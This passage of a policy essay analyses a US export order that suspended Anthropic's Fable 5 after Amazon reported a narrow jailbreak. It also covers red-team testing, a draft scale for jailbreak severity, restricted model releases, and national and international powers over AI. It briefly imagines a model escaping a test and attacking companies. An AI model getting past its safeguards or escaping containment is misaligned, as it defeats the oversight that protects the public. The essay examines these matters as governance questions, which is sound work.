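Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the restriction a week after Legion sued, which restored Legion's access but did not settle whether the law allows such an order.

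Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, fair, clear and set out in statute.

### What standards, tests and assessments contributed

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Amazon's bypass was narrow, so the testers could still have been right about the strength of the safeguards. But their result did not prevent the order. A report from Amazon triggered it, not a test by a government institute. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and also develops competing ones.

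Testing mattered more in ending the restriction. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI, the American testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers consider both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic had used its own risk assessment to decide how to release the model, putting heavy safeguards on the public version and limiting the other to a short list of users. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small bypass would let through only those. It had also written at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. None of this bound the government, so officials who discovered a bypass could treat it as a failure even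 though the company's assessment had predicted it.

No standard existed for how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Anthropic began drafting one afterwards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because it needed only a plain request.

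A common scale would have given both sides a better basis for their argument on 12 June. But the draft favours one of Hoefer's two approaches, the incremental-risk approach, because its first criterion lowers the score when other models can do the same thing. Anthropic used the same argument in its own defence. The draft also sets out how developers should respond, but not when a government should step in.

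### From one order to a practice

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to do this before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Sam Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

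GPT-5.6 was below the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework, so the government's request went further than the company's risk assessment. The wider release followed in July. A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies don't need such permission (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

The scheme is legally voluntary, since Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, rules out reading its framework as a mandatory licence. But a request is hard for a company to refuse two weeks after the government has forced a rival's product off the market. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that the scheme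 worked as a licence in practice.

The executive order directed the National Security Agency to build a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers. Officials finished the framework at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release, but it was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The United States therefore has a lasting procedure of some kind, but small developers can't prepare for its test because they aren't allowed to read it.

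Foreign governments have reason to worry too. The June order made no exception for allies, and the first exemption went to American organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international Mythos partners. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy connects these decisions with AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use advanced AI without depending on another government's permission. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that its tests depend on. The international plans that allied governments backed in the autumn dealt with safety and oversight but did not guarantee anyone access to American models.

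### Other direct powers

An export order mainly decides who may use a model. Other powers affect different parts of control.

| Power | Who may develop a model | Who holds weights and computing power | Who may use it | Who can stop or withdraw it | Whether people can direct and halt the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The June export order | Only by excluding foreign staff | No | Yes | Yes, in effect | No |
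| Chip export controls | Indirectly | Yes, for new chips | No | No | No |
| A licence to develop | Yes | If the licence sets conditions | If the licence sets conditions | Yes, by revoking it | Only if the licence requires proof |
| Public computing capacity | For public projects | Yes, for the public share | On public machines | On public machines | No |
| Competition law | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
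| Company governance | Within the company | Within the company | Within the company | Within the company | Only if the engineering works |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls can slow a developer before it has a dangerous model, which an order like the one in June cannot do. But they don't affect chips that customers already have, and suppliers can design new chips that comply. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Governments also change their minds. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, and by August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue.

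A licence to develop would answer more of the questions than any other power in the table. In 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed one for advanced models, but Congress did not adopt it. China has a narrower rule, which requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. So a government can check large numbers of services before release, although China's checks focus heavily on political content and don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

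An American president could not easily create a licence without Congress. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. Congress would also face constitutional limits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They class restrictions on releasing a model openly, or on access to it through a developer's servers, as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking that American courts are very reluctant to allow. A licence that focused on weights and physical security would probably be legally safer than one that controlled what researchers may publish.

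Public computing capacity lets a government control a model of its own, but gives it no power over other developers' models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,400 advanced chips. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, training a model to the EU's threshold for systemic risk would occupy the whole machine for three weeks. The leading developers have many times more computing capacity. Buying shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a government control either. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on its board.

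Competition authorities can block mergers, break up companies or order them to deal with rivals. They are slow, however. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge decided the remedies in September 2025. He ordered Google to share some data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, but did not make it sell its browser. Competition law also concerns market power, so a small company with a dangerous model might not break it.

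A company's own board can in theory decide almost everything in the table. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not keep him out without losing most of the company's staff. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. They require directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security, and they allow a safety committee to halt a release. The conditions are worth having because a state official can enforce them, but the committee must still be willing to stop a product that investors and staff want to sell.

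Governments can also act as customers. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's models stayed on the market, but many companies had a strong reason to choose another supplier.

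### Certifying countries

All these powers are national, so a developer could move to a country that doesn't use them. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for supervising AI and certify countries that meet them. National regulators would remain responsible for certifying companies and models. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries the chips and other inputs that developers need.

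Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits national authorities, and individual countries can restrict airlines whose home regulators fall short. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the agency found that Mexico met the standards again. The airlines' lost business gave the Mexican government a reason to fix its regulator.

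Malaysia is a useful example for AI, because it has many large data centres but none of the leading developers. It would probably go through these steps:

1. Malaysia passes a law that meets the shared standards. Data centres might have to report very large training runs, for instance, and developers might need an approved safety test before release.
2. It gives a regulator the staff and legal power to inspect data centres and stop a run.
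3. The international organisation's auditors read the law, interview the regulator and check a sample of its inspections.
4. If Malaysia passes, its companies can buy advanced chips and sell AI products to other members.
5. If it fails, it gets time to correct the faults, and members restrict trade if it doesn't.

Suppose a data centre operator there plans to buy 20,000 chips at $30,000 each. Losing the certificate would put a $600 million order at risk, so the operator would have good reason to lobby for a competent regulator. A published code doesn't create that incentive, and neither would Canada's planned Technology Stability Board if it followed the financial model.

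The scheme would cover more of the five questions than most existing powers do, because certified countries would have to control development, computing power and release. It would also have let the Commerce Department exempt people in certified countries from the June order, which would have made the order less crude.

But the penalty depends on the few countries that supply advanced chips and the machines to make them, chiefly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Malaysia would struggle without their products, but nobody could easily cut off the United States if it failed an audit. The auditors would also need an agreed standard for testing dangerous capabilities, and none exists. Without one, they might certify countries just for having the right offices and forms. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by calling a project military.

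### The commitments of autumn 2026

None of the international commitments that governments made or proposed in late 2026 includes trade penalties or any other power to stop a model. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came closest to a concrete promise. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The signatories commit to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

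Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. This order could leave AISI without legal powers for longer, because twenty very different governments may take years to agree on a compact.

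The talks between the United States and China involve the two governments with the most power over leading developers. After a summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If a model escaped from a test and attacked Chinese companies, a quick explanation could keep the Chinese government from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack.

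### Speed and arbitrary power

Governments have good reasons to want a power they can use in hours. Suppose that wrongly suspending a model costs its users and developer $500 million, and leaving a dangerous one on sale would cause $10 billion in damage. If a suspension would prevent all of the damage, it is worthwhile in expectation once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%:

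0.5 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 0.048

Officials would then be right to act on rather weak evidence. But if attackers could do 90% of the same damage with other models, the suspension would prevent only $1 billion in damage, and the probability would have to exceed 33% to justify it. Anthropic's comparison with other models therefore mattered a great deal, so officials should have to answer it, even if only after they have acted.

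The same freedom to act on weak evidence makes the power easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democrats, or who delays a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center doesn't rule out that the June order was legitimate, but outsiders can't tell, because the government keeps its criteria and evidence secret and was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the supply chain designation.

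The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, including which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Technical details could stay classified. The Commerce Department would restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. For a widely used product, the government would need to find broad, ongoing harm and send its evidence to Congress within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

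The expiry date would not have ended the June order sooner, because that order lasted only eighteen days. The written finding would have mattered more, since CAISI would have had to decide whether Amazon's technique met a known threshold. But requiring ongoing harm goes too far. Officials had disclosed no attack when they acted in June, and a government that discovered a model could help someone make a biological weapon should not have to wait for an attack before acting. It would be better to require a specific and serious risk, supported by a test.

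Giving CAISI this role could also damage its relations with developers, who may stop volunteering for testing if a bad result can lead to a ban. To address this, the Atlantic Council says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies choose to share. For that to work, CAISI would need a legal right to test models, similar to the European Commission's, and considerably more money.

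Published standards would limit officials' discretion here in a way they can't limit a company's when it certifies itself. With a standard for the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic could dispute a score, a judge could ask how officials reached it, and a rival could see whether the government treated both companies alike. Officials could still depart from the standard in an emergency, but they would have to give a reason. In the supply chain case, they eventually had to give their reason to a judge. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".
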